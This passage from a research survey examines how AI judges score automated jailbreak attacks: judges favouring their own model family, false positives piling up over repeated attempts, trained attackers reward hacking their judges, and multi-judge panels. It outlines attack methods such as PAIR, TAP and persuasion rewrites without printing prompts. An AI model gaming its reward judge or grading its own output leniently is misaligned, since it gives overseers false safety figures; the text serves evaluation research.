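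*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a possible case of a judge favouring a model from its own family. Its main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o regraded 150 of the responses. Both judges rated Claude 4.5 Opus safe in 40% of cases, but the Gemini judge rated Gemini 3 Pro safe in 26% of cases and GPT-4o did so in 18%. The paper calls this kinship bias. However, the percentages fit a sample of 50 responses per model, in which case the difference is only four responses. Treating that difference as bias also assumes that GPT-4o graded those responses correctly.

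A judge can be lenient towards a model from its own family even without a preference for familiar text. Models from one family share much of their training, so they may make the same mistakes about what is harmless. A target that misclassifies a harmful request as harmless will answer it, and a related judge may then misclassify the answer too.

*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had a second model check the first one's reasoning on exam questions that contained misleading cues. When the cue was a false appeal to authority, Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 66.5% of the time, and a chain of two Qwen models reached 74%. Accuracy was 83% with GPT-4o as the checker but 50% with Kimi-K2.5, which is also from another family. A checker from a different family can therefore greatly improve accuracy or reduce it. The experiment measured how well models correct each other, not whether they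 favour models from their own family.

If the attacker and the judge come from the same family, the measured success rate could be too high. Related models may share criteria for a successful answer. The attacker would then steer targets towards responses that the judge accepts, even if an expert would find them useless. A judge that reads the attack as well as the response might also adopt the attacker's framing and count a vague reply as a real answer to the harmful request. These effects are plausible but largely untested, because studies of family preference examine which model wrote the response, not which model wrote the attack.

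Some pipelines let the target judge itself, as Padmakumar and colleagues did in one version of their training. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models tend to rate output as less harmful when the conversation presents it as their own.

### Comparing judges instead of candidates

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurement of family preference. It used four families of models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied answers to 194 ordinary prompts, and a judge from each family compared the answers in pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge graded its own text, so the experiment measures family preference, not self-preference.

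Each comparison gives one point to the answer the judge prefers, or half a point to each answer if they tie. It also counts as a tie if the judge's preference changes when the order of the answers changes. Let P(j, c) be the average share that judge family j gives to candidate family c. Because the two answers always split one point, each judge's average over all four candidates must be 0.5, so differences in how strict the judges are don't affect the scores.

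What remains is

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b(c) is how well family c does with judges in general, and g(j, c) is the extra support that it gets from judge j. Family preference is the extra support when the judge and the candidate come from the same family, g(f, f).

The obvious test is to ask whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the other three. This doesn't work, because the answer depends on how good the family is. The b values sum to zero, so the other three families average −b(f)/3, and the same holds for g. Subtracting gives

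gap across candidates = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]

Awuni and colleagues instead keep the candidate fixed and ask whether it gets more support from its own family's judge than from the other three judges. The candidate's quality is then the same on both sides and cancels:

gap across judges = 4/3 × g(f, f)

The two methods give very different pictures of the same data:

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for the others | Gap across candidates | Other judges' support for it | Gap across judges |
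|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

(Llama's last figure differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

After accounting for answer quality, the Qwen and Yi judges both favour their own family by 0.076. Comparing each judge's scores across candidates makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the experiment and Yi's were the weakest. Quality adds 0.084 to Qwen's gap and subtracts 0.080 from Yi's. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers slightly less than half the points, but this was still considerably more than any other judge gave them.

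The average lift across the four families is 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The lift ranges from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Judges might favour models from their own family because those models' answers are better. To check, Awuni and colleagues had people compare some of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. Taking the human verdicts into account did not shrink the judges' preference for their own family. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because the two annotators whose labels they used agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

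The judges were also unreliable. They matched the human verdict on 57% of those 266 items, and in 55% of all pairs they picked a different winner when the order changed. Those reversals count as ties, so they may hide some of the favouritism. The lift was 21 points among pairs where the judge was consistent, but that subset overrepresents some judges, so the figure isn't a corrected estimate. The effect also depends on which models take part, and it fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge.

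### Why familiar text might score higher

A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, so researchers can measure how predictable a piece of text is to a particular judge. Awuni and colleagues measured this for the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25%, so tokens from the judge's own family were roughly twice as predictable.

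Adding predictability to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length cut the coefficient for belonging to the same family as the judge from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. This means that being in the judge's family raised a candidate's odds of support by about 12%, down from about 35%.

The result doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Another factor, such as similar training data, could make an answer both easier for a judge to predict and closer to what that judge rates highly. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also change the other coefficients, even if the new variable explains none of the original effect. Still, the result gives good reason to suspect familiarity. If it is the cause, family preference may be weaker for attacks that distort the target's usual way of writing, since the output would then be unfamiliar even to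 a judge from the same family.

### Judges that do not favour themselves

Other studies find that the effect varies from judge to judge and sometimes reverses. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then grade all the answers. Three trained people also graded each one on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The researchers modelled a judge's score roughly as

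judge's score = strictness + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote it) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

Here β is how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is self-preference and λ is family preference. The paper's example sets β to 0.8 and γ to 0.25, with no strictness term. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and the Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mostly on faithfulness to the source text, a criterion on which people saw little difference between the models. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were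 about 0.02 apart, which is close to how much such judges favoured themselves.

Results for more recent models are just as mixed. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with people's votes on Arena, a site where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own provider more than the voters did, while Claude Haiku disfavoured its own provider's systems. OpenAI's Luna had no preference for its own provider's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's, a bias that would not be removed by choosing a judge from a different company from the system it judges.

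A judge can also favour its own family by giving a rival a lower score. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge to rank itself first. It did so by giving Claude Opus 5 a score of 6.40, while the other two judges gave Claude 8.15 and 8.29.

Whether a judge appears to favour or penalise itself can depend on how researchers measure self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank medical answers, and every model placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. One of them, Terra, looked harsh towards itself when the researchers used scores instead of ranks, yet it ranked its own answer above 94% of competing answers. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answer a low score but gives the other answers even lower scores.

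Hard questions can also make a judge appear to favour its own answers. A judge that got a question wrong may not see why its answer is worse, and so may prefer it even without any bias towards its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes adjusting for this by comparing how often the judge prefers its own weak answers with how often it prefers equally weak answers from another model. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), one analysis attributed roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

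Accurate judges can still favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equal. Several judges that were very good at recognising clearly better answers still strongly favoured their own when the quality was similar.

### What happens when judges grade safety

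All of this research concerns the quality of ordinary answers, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues deliberately avoided potentially harmful prompts. A few safety benchmarks have checked whether the same bias affects judgements about harm. The clearest positive result is in an appendix to one of them.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Some prompts come from simulated children in distress, and others from people who want help exploiting a child and often disguise the request as fiction or professional work. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 served as both judges and targets.

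The researchers first checked whether each judge gave its own family a lower failure rate than other families, and saw no strong pattern. But the same kind of comparison across candidates was misleading in the Qwen and Yi example. GPT-5.4 failed 58% of the prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7%, and a difference that large would make slight favouritism hard to see.

They then fitted a regression to 7,489 individual verdicts, with separate terms for how strict each judge was and how often each target failed. This time the effect did appear, with a judge's odds of calling a response unacceptable about 30% lower when the response came from its own family (coefficient −0.350, odds ratio 0.70).

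The effect in percentage points depends on the starting rate. If an unrelated judge of equal strictness would flag 30% of a target's responses, a judge from the target's own family would flag about 23%. If the unrelated judge would flag 5%, the related one would flag about 3.6%. This difference is a meaningful error in an attack success rate, but it did not change the order of the models in CAREBench because their scores were far apart.

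Krishna-Kumar and colleagues call this same-family leniency. However, the regression appears to cover only five targets, and the only one from each judge's family is the judge itself. By the definitions used here, the result is evidence of self-preference and provides little evidence of how Claude Opus would judge another Claude model. Because the regression contains no human labels, it can show that judges were easier on themselves than their peers were, but not which judgements were correct.

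Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, reached the opposite conclusion about automated attacks on AI counsellors. GPT-4o mini plays a client who tries to draw the counsellor into harmful behaviour, and it also refines the attacks and judges the results. To check for bias, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the same responses. They reasoned that self-preference would make the two judges agree more often about counsellors from OpenAI. Agreement was 60% for GPT-3.5 and 62% for Gemini 2.5, so they found no sign of self-preference.

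This test can't rule out family preference, because the agreement rate doesn't show whether one judge is more lenient than the other. Suppose that two judges disagree about 40 of 100 responses from a GPT target, so their agreement is 60%. If the GPT judge calls all 40 harmless, its attack success rate is 40 points lower than the other judge's. If each judge calls a different 20 harmless, their success rates are identical.

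The low agreement between the two judges is more worrying. For five of the eight counsellors, agreement was not statistically distinguishable from 50%, and for Llama 3.1 it was only 41%. GPT-4o mini was both attacker and judge, which could partly explain the high success rates in the main results. The published agreement figures don't show whether GPT-4o mini flagged more responses than Gemini did, and testing whether its dual role raised the success rates would require a different attacker.

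Two other benchmarks tested the effect of removing from the panel a judge in the same family as the model being graded. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which grades the safety of AI agents' actions, replaced that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and regraded 250 samples for each of four targets. The share rated safe changed by at most 2 percentage points, or five samples, and none of the changes was statistically significant. *DistressBench* (2026), which grades support for people in crisis, found that no model gained materially from having a judge from its own family on the panel.

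These results are reassuring for benchmarks that use several judges. They are weaker evidence about a single judge, because one judge could be noticeably lenient with models from its own family and still rarely change the panel's verdict.

### Tests on jailbreaks

Tests in which several judges grade jailbreak attempts on several targets are too small to show whether judges favour models from their own family. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 as targets and used the same three models to judge each one, so every model also judged itself. The researchers recorded which verdicts were self-judgments, but they say that their 15 conversations are too few to establish a difference.

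*Into the Gray Zone* (2026) includes the human verdicts that ADVERSA lacks. It compares them with verdicts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judges on several targets, using 20 samples. Every judge's success rate was higher than the human one, by 15 and 25 points in the two examples the paper gives. It describes this bias as consistent across judges. But with 20 samples, each response changes the success rate by five points, so a family effect of 6.7 points would amount to little more than one response.

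The 6.7 points from *Who Judges Matters* cannot be carried over to attack success rates, because they come from a forced choice between two acceptable answers, while a jailbreak judge decides whether a single response is harmful enough to count as a successful attack. Most responses from a robust target are plain refusals, which even a very biased judge is unlikely to misread, so any preference would mainly affect borderline cases.

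The direction of the bias could also depend on what the judge is asked to score. If judges rate familiar text more highly, a judge asked whether a response is acceptable may be too lenient with models from its own family. But many jailbreak judges score how fully a response carries out the harmful request. Such a judge might rate a response from its own family as unusually clear and complete and give it a higher score, which would overstate the success rate. The CAREBench regression suggests leniency, but its judges rated the risk in a response, not how well it achieved an attacker's goal.

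### An experiment that would decide it

What matters for red teaming is whether a judge makes different errors on related and unrelated targets. If α is the true share of successful attacks, the expected result is

expected ASR = α × recall + (1 − α) × false positive rate

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two equally vulnerable targets will generally get different scores if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose that attacks actually succeed 10% of the time on both targets, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. If the judge catches 90% of the jailbreaks of an unrelated target, it reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.5%. If it catches only 70% for a target from its own family, it reports 11.5%.

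Using the same judges for every target doesn't stop them from favouring models from their own family. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) argues that differences in strictness among its five judges don't affect the gaps between targets, because the panel never changes. That is true only if the judges' errors are also the same for each target.

An experiment could estimate self-preference and family preference separately by taking two models from each of four families and using all eight as both targets and judges. In 8 of the 64 target-judge pairs, a model would judge itself; in 8, the other model from its family; and in 48, a model from a different family. The attacker should come from a fifth family. Human experts would label the responses without knowing which model wrote them, using the same written definition of a successful attack as the judges.

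A jailbreak judge can be strict or lenient with all models, so the analysis needs one more step than the one in *Who Judges Matters* to separate general leniency from family preference. If a judge catches 75% of a sibling model's real jailbreaks and unrelated judges catch 85% of the same ones, the 10-point gap might only reflect general leniency. If the judge also catches 80% of unrelated models' jailbreaks and the other judges catch 84%, then 4 of the 10 points are general leniency and 6 are family preference. The same calculation on harmless responses would show whether the judge raises fewer false alarms about models from its own family.

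Labelling would take the most work. By a standard calculation, distinguishing 80% recall from 73% takes about 570 real jailbreaks in each group (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). If attacks work 5% of the time, that means collecting about 11,400 responses per group. Having every judge grade the same responses would reduce the number somewhat. People could label only some of the responses, but they would have to include a random sample of those that no judge flagged. Otherwise the experiment would miss the jailbreaks that fooled all the judges.

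Researchers could then repeat the attacks with attackers from the judges' own families. If a judge wrongly flags harmless responses more often when a model from its own family wrote the attack, using related models inflates the success rate. Having the judge grade some responses without seeing the attack would show whether the attacker's framing causes these errors.

A separate test is needed to see whether judges are lenient towards models from their own family because the wording is familiar. A neutral model could paraphrase the responses, and people could check that the harmful content was still there. If the leniency disappeared, a pipeline could paraphrase every response before grading it. If it remained, a more likely cause would be a shared error about what counts as harmful, which paraphrasing would not fix.

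## Can an attacker raise its score by exploiting the judge's errors?

An attacker can benefit from a judge's errors without learning anything. If a single flagged response counts as a success, an attacker that makes enough attempts will eventually get a false positive by luck. This is a selection effect, whereas a learning effect occurs when training makes the attacker more likely to write attacks that draw false positives.

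Selection inflates success rates whenever a judge produces false positives, and the size of this inflation is easy to estimate. Researchers have shown that models can learn to exploit a judge while solving maths problems, but there is little direct evidence that red-team attackers learn to do so.

### False positives over many attempts

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share e of harmless responses, and an attacker makes N independent attempts at a request that the target never fulfils. The judge correctly passes all N responses with probability (1 − e)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false success is

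1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

Even a small error rate builds up quickly:

| False-positive rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | over 99% |
| 3.7% | 31% | 98% | over 99% |

The last three rates come from an experiment in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026). Biroli gave 400 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and collected 10,000 responses to each, randomly disturbing the model's numerical representation of the request each time. This is a form of Best-of-N that changes the representation instead of the spelling. Granite Guardian, a small safety model, and HarmBench's classifier each judged all four million responses. Biroli then labelled 500 of them without seeing the verdicts.

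Biroli puts Granite Guardian's false-positive rate on the 20 hardest requests at about 1.4%, and the published counts support this. Of the 200,000 responses to those requests, Granite Guardian flagged 2,893 that HarmBench's classifier did not. Biroli gave a definite label to 97 of these, and only two were harmful. At a 1.4% false-positive rate, 100 independent attempts have a 76% chance (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one false success.

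The hardest requests are those Granite Guardian flagged least often, so 1.4% is a low figure for this judge. Only about 14% of all its flagged responses were harmful by Biroli's labels, which implies it wrongly flagged roughly 3.7% of responses across the 400 requests. Biroli also fitted a statistical model with a single false-positive rate for all requests and got 0.3%. That model treats every flag above a shared minimum as a real jailbreak, which the hand labels contradict.

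After 10,000 attempts at each request, Granite Guardian had flagged at least 90 responses to each as harmful, so the attack success rate per request was 100%. When HarmBench's classifier also had to flag a response for it to count, the attack never succeeded on 39 of the 400 requests. Judge errors that accumulate over repeated attempts also help explain why Best-of-N fell from first place to last when the "Coin Flip" audit corrected for them.

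To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 attempts, a judge needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05% or less. Confirming this rate would take nearly 6,000 labelled harmless responses with no false positives. Most of the human checks described so far used a few hundred responses.

### When errors cluster

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the error rate is the same for every request. Suppose instead that the false-positive rate averages 1.4% but is 14% on one request in ten and zero on the others. After 100 attempts at each request, nearly all the error-prone requests have at least one false success, so the overall figure is 10%, not 76%. The formula therefore overstates the problem when errors are concentrated in a few requests. Biroli's errors were too widespread for this to lower the figure much.

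A judge's errors can also be concentrated in certain attacks. Biroli examined 30 of the requests more closely and found that about 1% of the disturbances put the target into an abnormal internal state. Granite Guardian flagged 65% of the target's responses in that state, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.4%, so most of Granite Guardian's flags were probably false.

If a judge's only errors come from such attacks, an attacker that draws 100 responses to a single disturbance has about a 1% chance of a false success, because it probably picked a disturbance that causes no errors. An attacker that tries 100 different disturbances once each has about a 48% chance. The average false-positive rate is 0.65% in both cases. Automated attackers usually vary their attacks, so they have many chances to find one that causes an error.

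A guided search may find such attacks more often than random sampling. When Biroli adjusted disturbances in a calculated direction, the target entered the abnormal state in 3 to 6 of 120 cases, compared with none for random adjustments. This happened even when the adjustment was supposed to make a jailbreak less likely, so the search reached the judge's errors as a side effect.

Long conversations also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) use one judge both to guide the attacker after every turn and to grade the result. They count an attack as a success if the judge gives a verdict of "severe violation" at any turn. They estimate that the judge gives this verdict wrongly about 5% of the time, and conclude that about 95% of the reported successes are real.

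That conclusion seems too optimistic. If 5% is the error rate for each turn, a full eight-turn conversation has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of a false success, and the attacker can retry conversations that fail. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are probably correlated, so both figures are rough. They also point out that a wrong verdict mid-conversation changes what the attacker does next, and a calculation based on final verdicts leaves out this effect.

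Their system can carry a judging error from one run to the next even without training. After each run, a language model extracts tactics from successful conversations and stores them in a library for later runs. If the judge wrongly marks a conversation as successful, the library could store its tactics as proven. One entry describes using social media to promote community safety, which does not sound much like an attack, but there is no evidence that it came from a judging error.

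### How training could reinforce an error

An attacker can learn to exploit a judge's error only if it first triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with a model trained to solve maths problems. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:".

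The researchers predicted which of these patterns the model would exploit first by calculating its exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × p × e

Here p is the share of responses in which the model produces the pattern before training, and e is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Each step used 256 responses. If the model produces one pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. If the model produces another pattern 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. The model should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

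The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs. The model did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below about 1.9 within the 300 training steps.

Overall accuracy poorly predicted which judge the model would exploit. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one. A judge can therefore do well on ordinary answers and still make errors that a model learns to exploit during training.

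Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When real successes are rare, a false one is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so it receives a large advantage. The Commonwealth Bank's training formula also gives rare successes a larger advantage. If one attack in a group of twelve gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is about +2.4. If six get a reward of 1, each has an advantage of about +0.8. False positives could therefore influence an attacker most when it is trained against a robust target.

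These results may not apply to red teaming, because Lyu and colleagues deliberately taught the model to produce the worthless patterns before reinforcement learning began. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation.

The judge in the maths experiment read the model's own answers, while a red-team judge mainly reads the target's. The attacker therefore has to get the target to produce the misleading text. This should be harder than writing it directly, although attackers are trained to steer the target's output. If the judge also reads the attack, the attacker can include text written specifically to manipulate the judge.

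### False successes at the Commonwealth Bank

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's pipeline has the clearest examples of false rewards in actual red teaming. Liu, Kemik and colleagues describe two ways an attack could earn a reward without achieving its goal.

An attacker that is supposed to slip personal information, such as a phone number, past a detector can raise its score by leaving the information out. It can also change a digit or use somebody else's number.

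Checking for the number is harder than it sounds, because a valid attack may disguise it with unusual characters or separators. The researchers tested four checks on 800 examples from their attacker:

| Check | Accepted when the information was missing | Rejected when it was present |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model check | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Text recognition and matching | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
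| TypeSafe Jev | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Jev is a commercial model built to make decisions instead of writing text. If the judge wrongly accepts an attack that lacks the information, training rewards the attacker for a shortcut, and if it wrongly rejects a valid disguise, the attacker learns to avoid a technique that works.

The judge also gave false rewards to attacks that produced the wrong violation. Opus 4.8 judged whether each response broke the policy that the attack was aimed at. The researchers found 274 cases in which Opus recorded a success but its written explanation suggested that the target had done something else wrong. One author compared each response with the attack's goal and success criterion, and concluded that none of the 274 attacks had achieved its goal.

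These 274 cases show that a strong general-purpose model can make this error repeatedly, but not how often, because the researchers picked cases that looked suspicious instead of sampling Opus's verdicts at random. Only one person reviewed them, and a second reviewer might have disagreed about some. Still, every suspicious case turned out to be wrong, which suggests that reading a judge's explanations is an easy way to find errors.

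The cases also don't show that the attacker learned to exploit Opus. Liu, Kemik and colleagues say that a judge's error isn't necessarily evidence of this. An attacker that writes thousands of attacks will sometimes cause the wrong violation by accident. It would be evidence of learning if the share of such cases rose over the 50 rounds of training by more than better attacks alone would produce.

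Replacing Opus with Jev as the judge might help. Jev rejected 223 (81%) of the same 274 cases. Jev is stricter in general, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because in a separate comparison it rejected only about a third of the successes that Opus had recorded. The researchers have no comparable set of confirmed successes, so they can't tell how many real successes Jev would reject. They also haven't yet trained an attacker with Jev as the judge.

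A judge trained to imitate Opus could inherit its mistakes. The researchers trained a much smaller model, Laya, on Opus's verdicts, and its agreement with Opus rose from 53% to 92%. This is useful if Opus is right, but we can't tell from the agreement rate whether Laya also credits the wrong violation.

### Defences used during training

The simplest defence is to fail closed, which means treating a missing result as a failed attack. The bank's pipeline does this with empty responses and unreadable verdicts. Removing these attempts before training also matters, because keeping them with a reward of zero would lower the group's average and make the other attacks look better than they were. Failing closed doesn't catch an offline filter, which needs a separate check.

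Developers can also use fixed rules to check facts that don't require judgement. The bank's live pipeline rewards an attack for evading the detector only if a direct match finds the required personal information in the attack. It also detects leaked instructions by searching the response for passages that match the original text.

Fixed rules work best for narrow facts, but an attacker can learn to exploit them too. In the maths experiment, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one worthless pattern. The model exploited another pattern instead, and in three of the four runs the exposure calculation correctly predicted which one.

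Another defence ties the reward to the chosen goal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does this by multiplying scores instead of adding them. A judge rates the target's response from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The reward is

a × (c + d) / 200

If an attack gets a very harmful and detailed response that has almost nothing to do with the goal (a = 1, c = 9, d = 9), the reward is only 0.09. Averaging the three scores and dividing by 10 would give 0.63. A response that matches the goal and scores 9 on all three gets 0.81.

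The formula can still reward a failed attack. If the judge considers a harmless response closely related to the goal and very detailed, with a = 8, c = 0 and d = 10, the response gets 0.4. A real success would earn more, but if every other attack in the group gets zero, training will still reinforce the attack that produced this response. The defence also depends on the same judge scoring a accurately.

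Liu, Jiang and colleagues use a bonus instead in their self-play training. The attacker earns extra reward if its rewritten request keeps the intent of the original, whether harmful or harmless. This discourages drift but doesn't rule it out, since an attacker may still earn more by changing the subject and losing the bonus. By contrast, when the reward is multiplied by a score for matching the goal, a score of zero cancels all of it.

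### Testing with a judge not used in training

These defences don't show whether an attacker has learned to exploit its training judge's errors. Researchers can check by grading the finished attacker with a different judge. A large drop in the success rate would be a warning sign.

In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) trained DialTree, an attacker that holds conversations of up to five turns. The training judge was HarmAug-Guard, a small safety classifier. If the classifier scored any turn above 0.5 for harmfulness, the whole conversation earned the full reward.

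This made false rewards likely. In the researchers' own tests, HarmAug-Guard wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless requests in one dataset and 27% in another. If it made independent errors at the lower rate on each of five turns, 31% of completely harmless conversations would earn the full reward. The real figure could be quite different, because these tests measured how well the classifier recognised harmful requests, not harmful responses.

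DialTree has a partial safeguard during training, which discards attacks that are malformed or that a separate classifier labels off topic. In a smaller version of the experiment, removing the topic check reduced the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 71.5% to 61.5%, and removing both checks reduced it to 47%. The topic check covers only the attacker's message, so it can't detect a response that HarmAug-Guard has misclassified.

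In the final evaluation, GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Reinforcement learning raised DialTree's average success rate from 30% to 83% against six closed models and from 44% to 80% against six open ones. These rates should not have risen so much if DialTree had learned only the quirks of HarmAug-Guard, so the increase is good evidence that much of what it learned was how to elicit harmful responses.

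Checking the score with a second judge is not conclusive, because different judges often make the same errors. An attacker that learned to elicit responses that look harmful but are useless could mislead both judges. In one published example, GPT-4o gave a score of 5 to a list of well-known ways for a character in a crime novel to avoid the police. An expert might not count that response as a success.

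Three authors also rated 132 exchanges from 30 conversations and agreed substantially with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.75). That is a small sample for detecting errors that an attacker may have learned to cause. Guo and colleagues list reward hacking as a remaining limitation.

### Direct evidence of attackers fooling their judges

The closest thing to a direct report of this exploitation comes from Padmakumar and colleagues, who looked for reward hacking in their own attacker. In early experiments, they trained it on a single goal and rewarded it whenever a detector from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, recorded a success. The attacks were usually simpler than in their later setup, and they saw more cases of reward hacking. The later setup used many goals, with a language model applying a separate rubric to each, and they found no significant examples of reward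 hacking in it.

This suggests that varied goals and rubrics make a judge harder to exploit. But the researchers changed several things at once, and they describe what they saw without counting cases. Also, the early reward came from a detector, not a language-model judge.

Their success rates are harder to interpret. On goals used in training, the attacker with the best validation results succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained model. A larger model from the same family as one of the training judges graded these attacks, using the same kind of rubric as in training. On new goals, where garak's detectors graded the attacks, the same attacker succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model.

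The gain therefore fell from 51 percentage points to about 8. Some of the original gain could have come from learning to satisfy the rubrics. But the goals changed along with the judge, and new goals are harder for any trained attacker. Some new goals also had a success rate of zero because the goal generator had altered them so much that the attacks no longer matched what the detector checked for. Grading the same attacks with both methods would separate these explanations.

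The direct evidence is limited to a few observations researchers made of their own systems, a controlled experiment in mathematics, and a set of judging errors that may have been accidental.

A direct test would save copies of the attacker throughout training and use each to attack the same target. People would label a random sample of the responses, including those the judge passed, to measure the judge's false-positive rate at each stage. Making more attempts doesn't change this rate, so an increase would suggest that the attacker was moving towards responses the judge misreads. Part of the increase could come from attacks that get past plain refusals and draw borderline responses, which are harder to judge. To allow for this, researchers could compare the training judge with one the attacker had never encountered and see whose errors grew faster.

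## Do judge panels and statistical corrections repair the score?

Researchers who don't trust the attack success rate from a single judge can have several judges vote on each apparent success, or they can measure how often the judge is wrong and adjust the rate with a formula. A panel can remove many false positives, but it can't find jailbreaks that the in-loop scorer missed, and its members often make the same mistakes. The formula works only if the error rates it uses match the attack and target being tested, and measuring those rates requires human labels.

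### Five judges vote on flagged attacks

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and had a panel check every apparent success. Franco ran the attacks with HackAgent, an open-source toolkit from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and used uncensored versions of the open model Qwen as attackers. Besides TAP and PAIR, Franco used two simpler methods. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority. H4RM3L applies fixed disguises such as ciphers.

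An in-loop scorer guided the searches and flagged 6,840 attempts as possible jailbreaks. Each flagged response then went to five judges from five companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. An attempt counted as a confirmed success if at least four of them voted that it was a jailbreak.

Franco gives the confirmed success rate and the share of flagged attempts that the panel confirmed. Dividing the rate by the share gives the success rate that the scorer alone would have reported:

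| Target and attack | Scorer's success rate | Panel's success rate | Flagged attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, PAIR | 49.4% | 7.7% | 84.5% |
| Opus 4.8, TAP | 15.7% | 8.5% | 45.6% |
| Opus 4.8, PAP | 5.4% | 3.0% | 44.8% |
| Fable 5, PAIR | 15.9% | 4.7% | 70.4% |
| Fable 5, TAP | 8.4% | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| Fable 5, PAP | 0.8% | 0.4% | 45.9% |
| Fable 5.1, TAP | 9.3% | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| Fable 5.1, PAP | 10.6% | 7.6% | 28.2% |

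The share rejected varies too much for a fixed discount to replace the panel. The panel also changes which attack looks best. PAIR was three times as successful as TAP against Opus 4.8 by the scorer's count, but TAP was slightly ahead by the panel's. This comparison is rough because the PAIR campaign covered only 38 of the 55 types of harm. PAIR could run eight conversations of up to twelve rounds for each request, which gave the scorer up to 96 chances to raise a false alarm.

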